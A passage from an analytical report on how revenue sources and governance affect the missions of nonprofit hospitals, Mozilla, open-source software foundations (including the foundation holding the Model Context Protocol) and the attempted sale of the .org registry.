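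Converting to for-profit status led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, provide fewer days of care to Medicaid patients, employ fewer social workers and have more intensive-care beds for surgery, which is profitable. Nonprofit hospitals got more emergency patients after a neighbouring hospital converted. The converted hospitals' overall profits did not clearly rise, because they lost tax exemptions, grants and donations. The researchers suggest that the public had been getting services worth about as much as the tax breaks it gave the hospitals.

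The direction of the estimated effects is more believable than their size, which is too large to take literally for an ordinary hospital. A rise of one standard deviation in the likelihood of being for-profit is estimated to cut emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, but the average hospital spent only about $40,000. Herpfer and colleagues reply that their method measures the effect on hospitals whose conversion depended on the law, which were probably in serious financial trouble. The method also requires that the laws affect hospitals only through conversion, but certificate-of-need laws restrict hospital investment directly.

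This study and the JAMA study disagree less than they seem to. The poor patients in the JAMA study were on Medicare as well as Medicaid, so that study provides little evidence about younger people with Medicaid alone or no insurance. Neither study found a link with mortality, although an earlier draft, *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023), had reported worse local health. Sloan found that converted hospitals admitted uninsured and Medicaid patients as readily as before, which is harder to reconcile with the fall in Medicaid care. However, his records end in 1996, and comparing hospitals before and after conversion does not fully remove selection bias.

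### Private equity and newer comparisons

Private-equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually a lot of debt, financed 20% of the conversions that Herpfer and colleagues studied. So far, the evidence on hospital deaths doesn't show the harm one might expect if these owners cut costs harder than an ordinary hospital chain. Cerullo, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, found no general rise in mortality among Medicare patients after private-equity purchases, and mortality after heart attacks fell relative to other hospitals. Research on nursing homes, however, has found declines in patients' health after buyouts. Much of this work compares one kind of for-profit owner with another, so it can't show what happens when a charity gives up its status.

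Recent comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals are also mixed. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports a slightly lower rate of in-hospital death after heart attacks at for-profit hospitals (6.26% against 6.53%) but more unplanned readmissions within 30 days. Neither comparison follows hospitals through a conversion, and for-profit hospitals tend to choose different locations and patients from the start.

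### The money and the activity

California preserved the money from Blue Cross very well, and the new foundations could pay for things that Blue Cross had never done. But the foundations were not insurers, so they did not continue the practice of accepting everyone at the same premium, which Blue Cross had largely abandoned before the conversion.

In Maryland, Larsen's consultants estimated how much a foundation could replace. They found that a $1 billion endowment would provide at least $40 million a year. With matching federal money, that could put 17,000 to 32,000 more adults on Medicaid, or it could subsidise insurance for about 12,000 people whom ordinary insurers would not accept. But CareFirst had more than 3 million members, so a modest change in its premiums or in whom it accepted could affect far more people. The foundations the consultants studied also seldom paid for insurance.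 They mostly gave short grants, typically under $50,000, to clinics and other care providers, and expected them to find other funding later.

To be tax-exempt, a nonprofit hospital has to run an emergency room open to everyone, whether or not they can pay. Converting to a for-profit ends that obligation, and the foundation that receives the proceeds of the sale has no emergency room of its own.

A sale contract can protect an activity directly. Sloan describes three teaching hospitals whose for-profit buyers agreed to set aside specific resources for teaching, research and charity care. Researchers who studied the sales found no harm to medical education. But all three hospitals were doing well financially at the time, and the researchers warned that the buyers might not keep their commitment in a bad year.

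## Mozilla and its search revenue

Unlike CareFirst, whose conversion regulators could stop because it needed their permission, Mozilla has never needed permission for the way it makes money. The Mozilla Foundation, a California nonprofit, wholly owns the company that develops the free web browser Firefox. But for about twenty years, most of Mozilla's money has come from search engines, mainly Google, that pay to be Firefox's default.

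### A taxable company inside a charity

Mozilla began in 1998, when the browser company Netscape published its source code for anyone to read, change and reuse. AOL bought Netscape, lost interest in the browser, and in July 2003 pledged $2 million to start the Mozilla Foundation. Microsoft's Internet Explorer then had more than 90% of users, and the foundation wanted to stop any one company from controlling how people reach the web.

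Firefox came out in November 2004, and its search income soon far exceeded the foundation's donations. Nobody was sure whether a search engine's payments counted as royalties or advertising fees for tax purposes. The difference mattered because a charity generally pays no tax on royalties, but it pays tax on income from a business unrelated to its purpose and can lose its exemption if that business grows too large. A public charity must also show that its support comes from a broad public, which is hard when one company provides nearly all of its income.

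In August 2005 the foundation therefore put Firefox into a wholly owned subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, which pays ordinary company tax. The encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation* says the company took over software development and business deals, while the foundation kept governance and policy. The IRS still audited the foundation over its earlier search income. Safekipedia's *Mozilla Corporation* reports the audit ended in 2012 with a payment of $1.5 million.

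Mozilla's arrangement resembles SDC's 1969 reorganisation on paper, but SDC's trustees set aside shares for employees and meant to sell the rest. Mozilla's staff have no shares, and the foundation has never offered any to investors, so nobody would get rich if the company went public or was sold.

The foundation depends financially on the company it is supposed to oversee. According to Mozilla, the foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants in 2023, and $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla businesses. The foundation's directors appoint the company's board, but a fall in Firefox's revenue would also leave less money for the foundation's charitable programmes.

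### How a default becomes money

When someone types a question into Firefox's address bar, the browser sends it to the default search engine with a code showing that it came from Firefox. The search engine displays advertisements next to the results. If the user clicks on one, the advertiser pays the search engine, which passes a share to Mozilla. Few people change the default, so a search engine will pay a lot for that position.

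Mozilla's income depends on how many people use Firefox, how often they search, and how much the search engine earns from each search. A rival that earns less per search than Google can't match Google's payment by offering the same percentage of its revenue. In resource dependence terms, Mozilla has one strong supplier of revenue, Google, and perhaps one weaker alternative, Microsoft's Bing.

According to the encyclopedia article, the corporation took in $66.8 million in 2006, 85% of it from Google. The table shows later years for the foundation and its companies combined. Nearly all the royalties come from search. The figures for 2014, 2020 and 2021 come from editions of the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*, and those for 2022 and 2023 from its *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

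| Year | Total revenue | Royalties | Royalties as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $330 million | $323 million | 98% |
| 2020 | $497 million | $441 million | 89% |
| 2021 | $600 million | $528 million | 88% |
| 2022 | $593 million | $510 million | 86% |
| 2023 | $653 million | $495 million | 76% |

Mozilla reports $658.5 million of income related to Firefox for 2024. It says it has about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt, and that its assets have grown by $620 million since 2020. That growth implies it had very roughly $800 million in 2020.

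The fall in the search share overstates how independent of search Mozilla has become, because less of the fall came from new products than the table suggests. Royalties fell in 2023 because some distribution deals were not renewed, and display advertising fell as well. Much of the other income that replaced them came from investing reserves that Mozilla had built up from search money.

Mozilla says Firefox has about 200 million monthly users. The 2023 royalties come to about $2.50 per user. A small payment from each user would replace that revenue, but Firefox and all its main competitors are free.

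### Decisions against Google's interest

In November 2014 Mozilla dropped Google as its default search engine in the United States and signed a five-year contract with Yahoo. The switch shows that Google could not dictate terms to Mozilla while another bidder existed, but it isn't evidence that Mozilla gave up money for its principles, because Yahoo reportedly guaranteed $375 million a year, more than Mozilla's entire royalties for 2014. Many users manually switched back to Google. After Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla cancelled the contract under a change-of-ownership clause and returned to Google. The lawsuits that followed ended in a settlement, and Mozilla's 2019 accounts include $338 million from it before tax, equal to about a quarter of its current reserves.

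In 2019 Firefox began to block many tracking cookies by default. These small files let advertising companies, including Google, follow people from one website to another. Mozilla had planned a broader block in 2013 but shelved it after advertisers protested. The 2019 block put little of Mozilla's own income at risk, since a search advertisement depends mostly on what the user has just typed. Apple, a commercial company that gets far more money from Google than Mozilla does, was already blocking such cookies in its Safari browser.

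Mozilla's treatment of ad blockers is more convincing evidence of resistance. Ad blockers can remove the ads on Google's results pages, and Mozilla earns nothing from blocked ads. In 2024 and 2025 Google phased out Chrome's older extension system, which the most powerful blockers rely on, but Firefox kept it. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the corporation's chief executive, told The Verge in December 2025 that banning ad blockers from Firefox might bring in another $150 million, and that he did not want to do it because it felt "off-mission". If his estimate is right, Mozilla is turning down the equivalent of almost a third of its 2023 royalties.

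Banning the blockers would also drive away some of Firefox's most loyal users, so Mozilla's self-interest partly coincides with its mission. A company with impatient shareholders might still have banned them for the money.

### Decisions that critics call drift

In 2014 Mozilla agreed to support copy protection for online video by offering users a module, written by Adobe, whose code outsiders could not inspect. This conflicted with the principle, on which Mozilla had built its browser, that anyone should be able to inspect the code. Mozilla's leaders disliked the technology but expected people to leave a browser that could not play Netflix. The pressure came from the need to keep users, and no funder had asked for the change. A browser funded by donations would have felt the same pressure, though with less money at stake.

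Mozilla's move into advertising is a clearer case of following revenue. It put sponsored tiles on Firefox's new-tab page in 2014, dropped them after protests, and later brought sponsored links back. In 2024 it bought Anonym, an advertising-measurement company founded by former Meta executives. Weeks later, without asking users, it turned on an experimental Firefox feature that gave advertisers aggregate data on how well their ads worked. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint. Mozilla argued that advertising would not disappear and that Mozilla could help make it less intrusive.

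That argument has some merit, because advertising income could end Mozilla's dependence on Google. But Mozilla would then depend on an industry whose interests often conflict with users' privacy, and so far advertising has replaced little of the income from Google.

In February 2025 Mozilla introduced terms of use for Firefox and removed a long-standing promise never to sell users' data. It explained that some laws define a "sale" so broadly that the term could cover its sharing of aggregated data with partners. Within days it also rewrote a licence that seemed to give it wide rights over whatever people typed into the browser. The legal explanation was plausible, and Mozilla had not been caught selling browsing histories, but it would have had less need to remove the promise if it had no advertising partners.

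The layoffs did more lasting harm to the public-interest work. In August 2020 the corporation cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff, including most of the team building Servo, an experimental browser engine (the software that turns a website's code into a page on the screen). Mozilla blamed the pandemic, but its royalties fell only slightly that year. In November 2024 the foundation laid off about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division, although the group's reserves were still growing. Mitchell Baker, who ran the corporation until early 2024, earned about $6.9 million in 2022. Mozilla defended her pay as normal for the technology industry.

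Mozilla still funds philanthropic programmes. It says it has invested $125 million in them since 2020, which is very roughly $25 million a year, or about 4% of Firefox's annual revenue.

### The case against Google

In 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google over the payments that Mozilla depends on. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) then had to choose a remedy. Google had paid billions to be the default in browsers and on phones, which had kept rivals from gathering the searches they needed to improve.

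The government wanted the judge to ban Google's payments. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, had testified that Firefox produced about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. He warned of a spiral in which cuts to Firefox would make the browser worse and drive away more users.

In September 2025 Mehta prohibited exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying for defaults. He wrote that ending the payments would do substantial and "in some cases, crippling" harm to the companies that receive them (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also feared that browser makers might keep Google as the default without payment, since users prefer it, or take money from a search engine he considered worse. In December the *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) settled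 the details and limited default contracts to one year, which left Mozilla with its income but without the security of a long contract.

Both sides appealed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that Mehta weighed the harms in the wrong order. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court ruling about du Pont, a chemical company that had illegally acquired shares in another company. The trial judge had refused to make du Pont sell the shares because a sale would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court overruled him, holding that a court must first find a remedy that restores competition and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that work. By this reasoning, Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban before he considered the harm to Mozilla.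 He had conceded that a ban might help, and expressed only "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution".

The government also objects that the payments discourage Apple from building its own search engine. That concern applies much less to Mozilla, which has never had Apple's resources. The government accepts in its brief that if a partial ban would work as well as a complete one, the judge could consider which would do less harm to third parties. That could allow an exemption for small browsers, but the government does not propose one for Mozilla.

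Mozilla filed its own brief in August 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026), it supports neither party in the wider case but warns that a ban could force it out of the browser market. It cites its own research finding that revenue would drop sharply if Bing became the default. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that Mehta condemned the payment system in his liability ruling and then left it in place. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the government and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

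### Could Mozilla survive a ban?

Mozilla's warning serves its own interests, but its accounts partly support it. Mozilla expects to spend about $650 million in 2026, some 80% of it on core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. If it lost royalties at the 2023 level and cut no spending, its reserves would last a little under three years. At a 4% annual payout, those reserves would produce about $56 million a year, while the core products cost some $520 million. Covering that cost at the same rate would take an endowment of $13 billion. Saving more of the Google money would have given Mozilla more time, but it could never have given Firefox, at its present size, the security that the Wellcome Trust gave the Sanger Centre.

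These calculations assume that nothing would replace Google's payments. Microsoft would probably pay something, and a much smaller Mozilla could maintain a browser with fewer features. So a ban is more certain to threaten Mozilla in its present form than to end Firefox. But Mozilla would have to pay for security fixes and compatibility with a changing web however few people used the browser, and a Firefox with fewer features might lose users faster.

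### New leaders and a bet on AI

Baker stepped down as chief executive in February 2024, and Laura Chambers ran the corporation until Enzor-DeMeo took over in December 2025. Particle.news' *Mozilla Reshapes Firefox Leadership, Positions Browser as Privacy-First AI Platform* reports that Ajit Varma became head of Firefox at the same time, and that Mozilla planned to rely less on Google's search money over three years.

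Chatbots threaten that money because Mozilla earns nothing under the old contracts when someone asks a chatbot instead of searching Google, but chatbot companies might also pay for a place in the browser. Mozilla is spending about a fifth of its 2026 budget on what it calls trustworthy, open-source AI, including grants and investments in start-ups. It judges its projects by a "double bottom line" of mission and money. The mission requires every product to offer either useful, trustworthy AI or no AI at all, and the financial target is more varied revenue.

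By August 2026 Firefox was testing an AI window that could search the web and group tabs (Mendes, 2026, *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more*). The same month it added Startpage, a privacy-focused search engine, as a built-in option in five European countries. Firefox users were already running over a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). In October Mozilla launched a version of Firefox for organisations, which *Introducing Firefox Enterprise* presents as a way to depend less on a few large technology suppliers. These products are too new to show whether they can replace much search income.

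Mozilla also needs to win back Firefox users. In late September it unveiled the browser's biggest redesign since 2021, and Varma discussed how to bring back the general public in BDM's *Nous devons donner aux internautes une raison de redécouvrir Firefox* (2026).

### Purpose kept, or only the form?

The case that Mozilla kept its purpose rests mostly on Firefox, which still blocks trackers, allows strong ad blockers, and has public source code. Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral* describes its engine as the only mainstream one not controlled by a company that makes most of its money from advertising or selling devices. Opera, a Norwegian browser maker with ordinary shareholders, switched from its own engine to Google's in 2013 and sold its browser business to Chinese investors three years later. Mozilla faced similar competition but had no shareholders to press for either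 step, though one comparison can't prove that ownership made the difference.

The first argument against Mozilla is that Firefox has lost most of its share of browser use. Faster Than Normal puts that share at nearly 30% in 2009 and between 2.5% and 6% now, depending on how it is counted. With so few users, Mozilla has little influence over the web, because developers can stop testing their sites on Firefox and larger companies can ignore Mozilla's views on technical standards. Search payments probably had little to do with most of this loss. Google promoted Chrome on the most visited site in the world, and people moved to phones that came with another company's browser. But the payments may have made the decline easier for Mozilla to tolerate, since its revenue doubled between 2014 and 2023 while Firefox's share shrank.

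The search money has clearly affected Mozilla's independence. Google appoints none of Mozilla's directors, and nothing in these decisions shows it controlling Mozilla's work the way HGS controlled TIGR's. Yet Mozilla, which was founded to challenge a technology monopoly, is now asking a court to preserve payments from another. Mozilla may be right that a ban would leave the web with fewer independent browsers, but it has too much to lose to be a disinterested judge of the question, even though the foundation owns all the shares.

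## Open-source software foundations

Mozilla owns the Firefox name, but anyone may copy the browser's code and release a competing browser under another name. The same is true of thousands of other programs, many of them maintained by nonprofit foundations that technology companies fund. If the people in charge of such a program change direction, those who disagree can leave and keep developing their own copy of the code, an option patients don't have when a nonprofit hospital converts to a for-profit.

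### The licence and the name

Copyright law lets a program's author decide who may copy it. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance, along with the source code and the right to change it, pass it on and make money from it. Permissive licences, such as the Apache and BSD licences, require little more than credit. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) that covers Linux, also require anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms.

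A project's owner can release the next version on stricter terms but in practice can't withdraw the permission already given for older versions. Anyone who dislikes the new terms can take the last open version and continue it separately, which programmers call forking. Forking offers a protection similar to the Sanger Centre's immediate release of its data, except that a fork also needs programmers, servers and users willing to switch.

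A fork of a foundation's software needs a new name, because the name is most of what the foundation holds. A typical foundation owns the trademark, the web address and the servers from which people download the program. The copyright usually stays with whoever wrote each piece, although some foundations ask contributors to sign it over. Scattered copyright makes it harder to change a copyleft project's licence. To put Linux under a different licence, someone would have to get the agreement of thousands of contributors or rewrite their code.

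### Members who are people and members who are companies

The Apache Software Foundation, founded in 1999, is a charity whose members are individuals. Its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,188 members and compares their role to that of shareholders. Existing members choose new ones from among the programmers who have contributed most. The membership elects nine directors, and corporate sponsors have no vote.

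Apache took in $3.87 million in its 2026 financial year, including $1.9 million from its sponsorship programme and $1.75 million from donations. Donations were $112,000 the year before. Nearly all of the 2026 donations came from Anthropic, which gave $1.5 million, and Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security and gave $250,000.

Anthropic therefore supplied 39% of the year's revenue, and without its gift Apache would have lost about $50,000. Resource dependence theory predicts that a donor of that size will gain influence. Apache has some protection, since its net assets would cover two years of spending and it does not employ most of the people who write its software. But the two gifts were the first money for a $10 million programme on AI infrastructure. Apache still has to raise about $8 million more, and AI companies are the obvious donors to ask.

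The Linux Foundation is a trade association, a nonprofit that serves the common interests of an industry. Under its *Bylaws* (2024), each company in the top membership class, Platinum, appoints one director, up to twenty in total. That director must work for the company or sit on its board, and the company can replace them at any time. The Gold members together elect three directors, and the Silver members elect one. The board can add up to five more, including one from the foundation's technical advisers. Charities, universities and government agencies can join only as Associates, who have no vote.

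The Linux Foundation is also about eighty times Apache's size. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecast revenue of $311 million for that year: $133 million from memberships and donations, $84 million from services to projects, $59 million from events, $30 million from training and certificates, and the rest from other sources.

The two forms differ in law as well as in who votes. Apache's property is charitable, so the restrictions that stopped the Queen of Angels board apply to it. The Linux Foundation is a mutual benefit corporation, which exists to serve its members, and its stated purpose covers almost any work on open technology. But its members have no claim on its property, and if it closes, the board must pass any remaining property to organisations that further the same purposes.

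### Three companies change their licences

Some of the most widely used open-source programs had no foundation and were controlled by companies with investors. These companies included Elastic, which made Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data; HashiCorp, whose programs included Terraform, which sets up cloud servers from a written description; and Redis, which controlled the fast database of the same name. All three complained that others, especially large cloud providers such as Amazon, were selling services based on their code and contributing little in return.

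Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis could each change their licence terms without asking outside contributors. Contributors to Elasticsearch and Terraform had signed agreements that let Elastic and HashiCorp relicense their work, and the original Redis licence let anyone build a version with more restrictive terms. Elastic and Redis adopted, among other terms, a licence that requires anyone selling the program as a service to publish the code for the whole service. HashiCorp chose a licence that forbids competing products but makes each version open source after four years.

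According to the dates in Fast Wonder Blog (2026), Amazon launched its fork, OpenSearch, 68 days after Elastic's new terms took effect in February 2021. The Linux Foundation launched the OpenTofu fork 26 days after HashiCorp's change in August 2023, and the Valkey fork 8 days after Redis's change in March 2024.

CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities, compared the contributors to the original projects with those to the forks. It counted people with at least five commits, or saved changes (ten for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch). Redis lost the most. According to figures shown at FOSDEM, a European open-source conference, twelve outsiders made 54% of the commits to Redis in the year before the change. They added only 12% of the new lines, so many of their commits must have been small. In the six months after the change, no outsider reached five commits. Its fork,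 Valkey, had 29 regular contributors from ten companies in its first six months, 18 of whom had previously worked on Redis.

Relicensing Terraform put few outside contributions at risk. Two outsiders had made less than 1% of its changes beforehand, and outside involvement barely changed afterwards. Its fork, OpenTofu, attracted 31 people from eleven companies in its first year, none of whom had contributed to Terraform. Slashdot's *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?*, which summarises the research, notes that Elasticsearch was also mainly the work of its company's own staff before and after relicensing. Amazon's employees still wrote well over half of the Elasticsearch fork OpenSearch, which Amazon handed to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

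These counts leave out occasional contributors and do not measure software quality, but they suggest that a restrictive licence drives outsiders away only where a company had let them do much of the work.

Most forks fail, and Voss argues that these survived because users could replace the old program without changing anything else in their systems. Valkey, for example, reads the same files as Redis and accepts the same commands. Money also mattered, as Valkey's contributors came from Amazon, Google, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, several of which sold or relied on Redis. If a program were used mainly by small laboratories, the legal right to fork it would be the same, but there would be far less chance that anyone could afford to do so.

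Elastic went back to offering an open-source licence in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. Both chose the AGPL, a copyleft licence that requires a company to share its changes if it modifies the program and offers it over the internet. Both also kept their restrictive licences as alternatives.

Redis's chief executive admitted that the licence change had hurt relations with its community, which fits the loss of contributors. But Elastic had lost almost none, and its founder said the restriction had worked because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products. HashiCorp kept its restrictive licence when IBM bought it in 2025, despite the OpenTofu fork. Forks gave users an alternative in all three cases, but there is no clear pattern of forks forcing companies to back down.

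The companies complained, fairly, that they had paid for most of the programming while a much larger firm could earn money from the result. The forks kept the code open and also protected Amazon's business.

### WordPress: a foundation without independence

WordPress, a free program for building websites, runs roughly four in ten of the world's sites. Its co-founder, Matt Mullenweg, also runs Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting. In 2010 Automattic gave the WordPress trademark to a new charity, the WordPress Foundation, which was supposed to protect the name from any one company's interests.

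The charity immediately licensed the WordPress name back to Automattic for exclusive commercial use. Mullenweg sat on the charity's three-person board. He also personally owned WordPress.org, the website from which WordPress sites download updates and plug-ins (add-on programs).

In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly attacked WP Engine, a rival hosting company controlled by the private-equity firm Silver Lake, for contributing too little to WordPress. By his count, Automattic gave the project nearly 4,000 hours of work a week and WP Engine fewer than 50. Automattic demanded 8% of WP Engine's revenue, in cash or in staff time, for using the WordPress trademark. When WP Engine refused, Mullenweg cut off its access to WordPress.org, so its customers could no longer update their sites in the usual way. WP Engine sued in October. Ten days later WordPress.org took over one of WP Engine's most popular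 plug-ins and renamed it.

In December 2024, a federal judge ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore WP Engine's access and return its plug-in while the case continued. She based the order mainly on interference with WP Engine's contracts and did not address whether the charity was serving its purpose. Automattic filed its own trademark claims in 2025.

Mullenweg's grievance was much the same as Elastic's, and the numbers gave it some support. But he could act on it without persuading anyone, because he controlled Automattic, had a seat on the charity's board and owned the website. A competitor that could afford a lawsuit stopped him. Staff who disagreed could leave, and in early October 2024, 159 of them, about 8% of Automattic's workforce, took a payment to do so.

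The GPL allowed anyone to fork WordPress, which began as a fork of an older program. But forking the code would have solved little, because site owners depended on WordPress.org for updates and tens of thousands of plug-ins. To reduce that dependence, a group of WordPress developers launched FAIR, an alternative system for distributing updates and plug-ins, under the Linux Foundation in June 2025.

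### Capture or a balance among rivals

The best evidence that companies have captured the Linux Foundation is a 2016 change to its rules. Individuals had been able to join for $99 a year and elect two directors. The foundation removed that right without announcing it, according to Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership*. Softpedia, citing the programmer Matthew Garrett, reported that platinum members were then paying $500,000 a year.

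The Linux Foundation stopped letting ordinary contributors elect two of its directors, which left no director elected that way. Karen Sandler had recently said she would stand for one of the two seats. She ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that was funding a lawsuit to make VMware, a Linux Foundation member, comply with the GPL. The foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, said the change matched the practice of similar organisations. Nobody has shown that Sandler's candidacy was the reason for it.

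Critics also point to how little the foundation spends on Linux itself. Lunduke, in *Linux Foundation Drops Linux Spending to Historic Lows in 2024*, calculates that this spending fell from 3.4% of revenue in 2021 to 2.3% in 2024. The $8.4 million forecast for 2025 would be 2.7%. This is weak evidence of drift, because companies employ most Linux programmers directly and so little of the money spent on Linux passes through the foundation. The foundation also now supports many other projects.

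The case for balance rests partly on the board's membership, which in 2025 included people from Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and Huawei. The bylaws allow any one corporate family at most two directors, and only one from each membership class. To do what Redis did, a company would have to persuade its rivals to accept terms that favoured it over them. The CHAOSS comparison also supports the case, since the forks drew on more companies than the originals did, and the difference was clearest for forks launched by a neutral foundation.

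However, rivals watch one another only where their interests differ. Every large company that ships Linux might prefer relaxed enforcement of the GPL, and a board of such companies would have no reason to object. The Linux Foundation therefore protects a project well against a single company but poorly against a view that most of the industry shares. In a sense this isn't mission drift, because a trade association is meant to serve its industry. The public benefits as long as it wants the same thing as the industry, as it usually does with reliable shared software.

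A trade association can still give individuals a say. The OpenInfra Foundation, which looks after cloud software, has individual members as well as corporate ones. Companies can also influence a foundation made up of individuals, because they can employ its members. Under Apache's rules, a company that wants influence has to hire people whom other members already respect, which is slower and less certain than paying dues.

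### AI agent standards

AI companies began to use the same structure in December 2025, when Anthropic announced that it was giving the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP, which Anthropic had published a year earlier, is a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The foundation also received two projects for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions, such as searching a database or editing a file. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

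The new Agentic AI Foundation allocates board seats in the same way as the Linux Foundation. It has eight Platinum places, which each cost $350,000 a year and come with a guaranteed seat. Gold members pay $200,000 a year and share one elected seat. Universities and charities join free but have no vote. Anthropic, OpenAI, Block, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg hold the Platinum places, and each also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects.

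The foundation grew quickly, to 190 members by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). In August it accepted Agent2Agent, a protocol Google had started for passing work between agents. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that it had ten projects by October, including new ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba.

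Anthropic gave up only some of its control over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) when it donated the project to a foundation. The foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects, while each project's maintainers run its technical work. Under MCP's current rules, two lead maintainers can veto any technical decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the rules. Both work for Anthropic, and the second became a lead maintainer in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

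The Model Context Protocol gives these roles to individuals instead of companies, partly to prevent capture by one organisation, according to its original governance proposal. This stops companies from buying a role, but not from employing the people who hold one. The second lead maintainer worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic.

Anthropic's rivals are still in a much stronger position than WP Engine was. Two-thirds of the core maintainers, who include employees of OpenAI and Amazon, must approve any change to the rules. A Linux Foundation company, which also sets the policy on the use of the name, must then approve it too. Contributors keep their copyright. The code is under the permissive Apache licence, so OpenAI or Google could fork MCP at any time and could easily afford to. An Anthropic veto that plainly favoured Anthropic would probably prompt a fork, although two competing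 versions would be a nuisance to everyone who had built on the original.

Rivals have shown some signs of working together. In January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released a joint extension to MCP that lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat, and both ChatGPT and Claude adopted it. Nalley (2026), an Amazon manager who chairs the foundation's board, says in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the neutral foundation made this possible. But ChatGPT already supported MCP when Anthropic still owned it, so the companies might have cooperated without the foundation.

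Commercial interest explains most of these gifts. A connection standard is worth more to its inventor when competitors use it too, much as free gene data was worth more to Merck than to a company that sold gene data. None of the ten projects is a leading model sold by Anthropic or OpenAI. Zemlin acknowledged in the 2025 report that no open model had yet become to AI systems what Linux is to operating systems.

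## Attempts to sell the .org registry and edX

The .org registry is the master list of internet addresses ending in .org, and only one organisation at a time can run it. A charity that dislikes how the registry is run can't copy it and leave, as users of a foundation's open-source program can do with the code. If the charity moves to another ending, it gives up the address its supporters know. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, agreed to sell the registry to a private-equity firm, but it needed an outside body's consent and did not get it. In June 2021 Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to sell edX, their nonprofit website for university courses, and that sale went through.

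### What the Internet Society was selling

The Internet Society won the right to run .org in a 2002 competition held by the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates internet names. A commercial company had run the registry until then. The society proposed a new nonprofit subsidiary, Public Interest Registry (PIR), designed to serve noncommercial users. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), PIR had revenue of nearly $95 million in 2018 and gave more than $48 million of it to the society.

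PIR's contract with ICANN used to cap the wholesale price it charges for each address, which was $9.93 a year in 2019. In April 2019, ICANN proposed lifting the cap. IP Twins' *ORG* (2020) counts 3,252 public comments against the proposal and six in favour. ICANN lifted the cap on 30 June (Peters, 2019), and on 13 November the society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a newly formed firm.

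With 10.5 million addresses registered, each extra dollar on the price would bring in about $10.5 million a year if few owners left. Lifting the cap therefore probably made the registry more valuable to a buyer. Tech Monitor reported that Richard Kirkendall, who ran the address seller Namecheap and had formally challenged ICANN's decision, said the timing disturbed him.

### The case for an endowment

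Ethos offered $1.135 billion, a figure the society disclosed about two weeks after announcing the deal. The society's chief executive argued in *ISOC sold the .org registry to Ethos Capital for $1.1B* (Sullivan, 2019) that the money would form an endowment producing roughly what PIR paid the society each year. To match PIR's $48 million, the endowment would have had to pay out about 4.2% a year, an ordinary rate for a permanent fund. The society would have drawn its income from a range of investments instead of a single product, so a fall in demand for .org addresses could no longer have hurt it. A member of PIR's board wrote in CircleID (2020) that the board had approved the sale unanimously.

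The society's case was weaker on price. According to Domain Name Wire (2019), the registry would have sold for much more in a competitive process. The society was also giving up any extra income from the end of the price cap.

The endowment would also have paid for the society's general work, but .org's users might have borne the cost. Ethos was offering about 24 times what PIR gave the society each year. The deal depended on a $360 million loan that PIR would have had to repay, almost four times PIR's annual revenue. Ethos could have earned its return by adding services or cutting costs, but the obvious way was to raise prices.

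### ICANN's refusal

Section 7.5 of PIR's contracts with ICANN required PIR to get ICANN's written approval for a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. Clarivate notes that ICANN routinely approves such requests.

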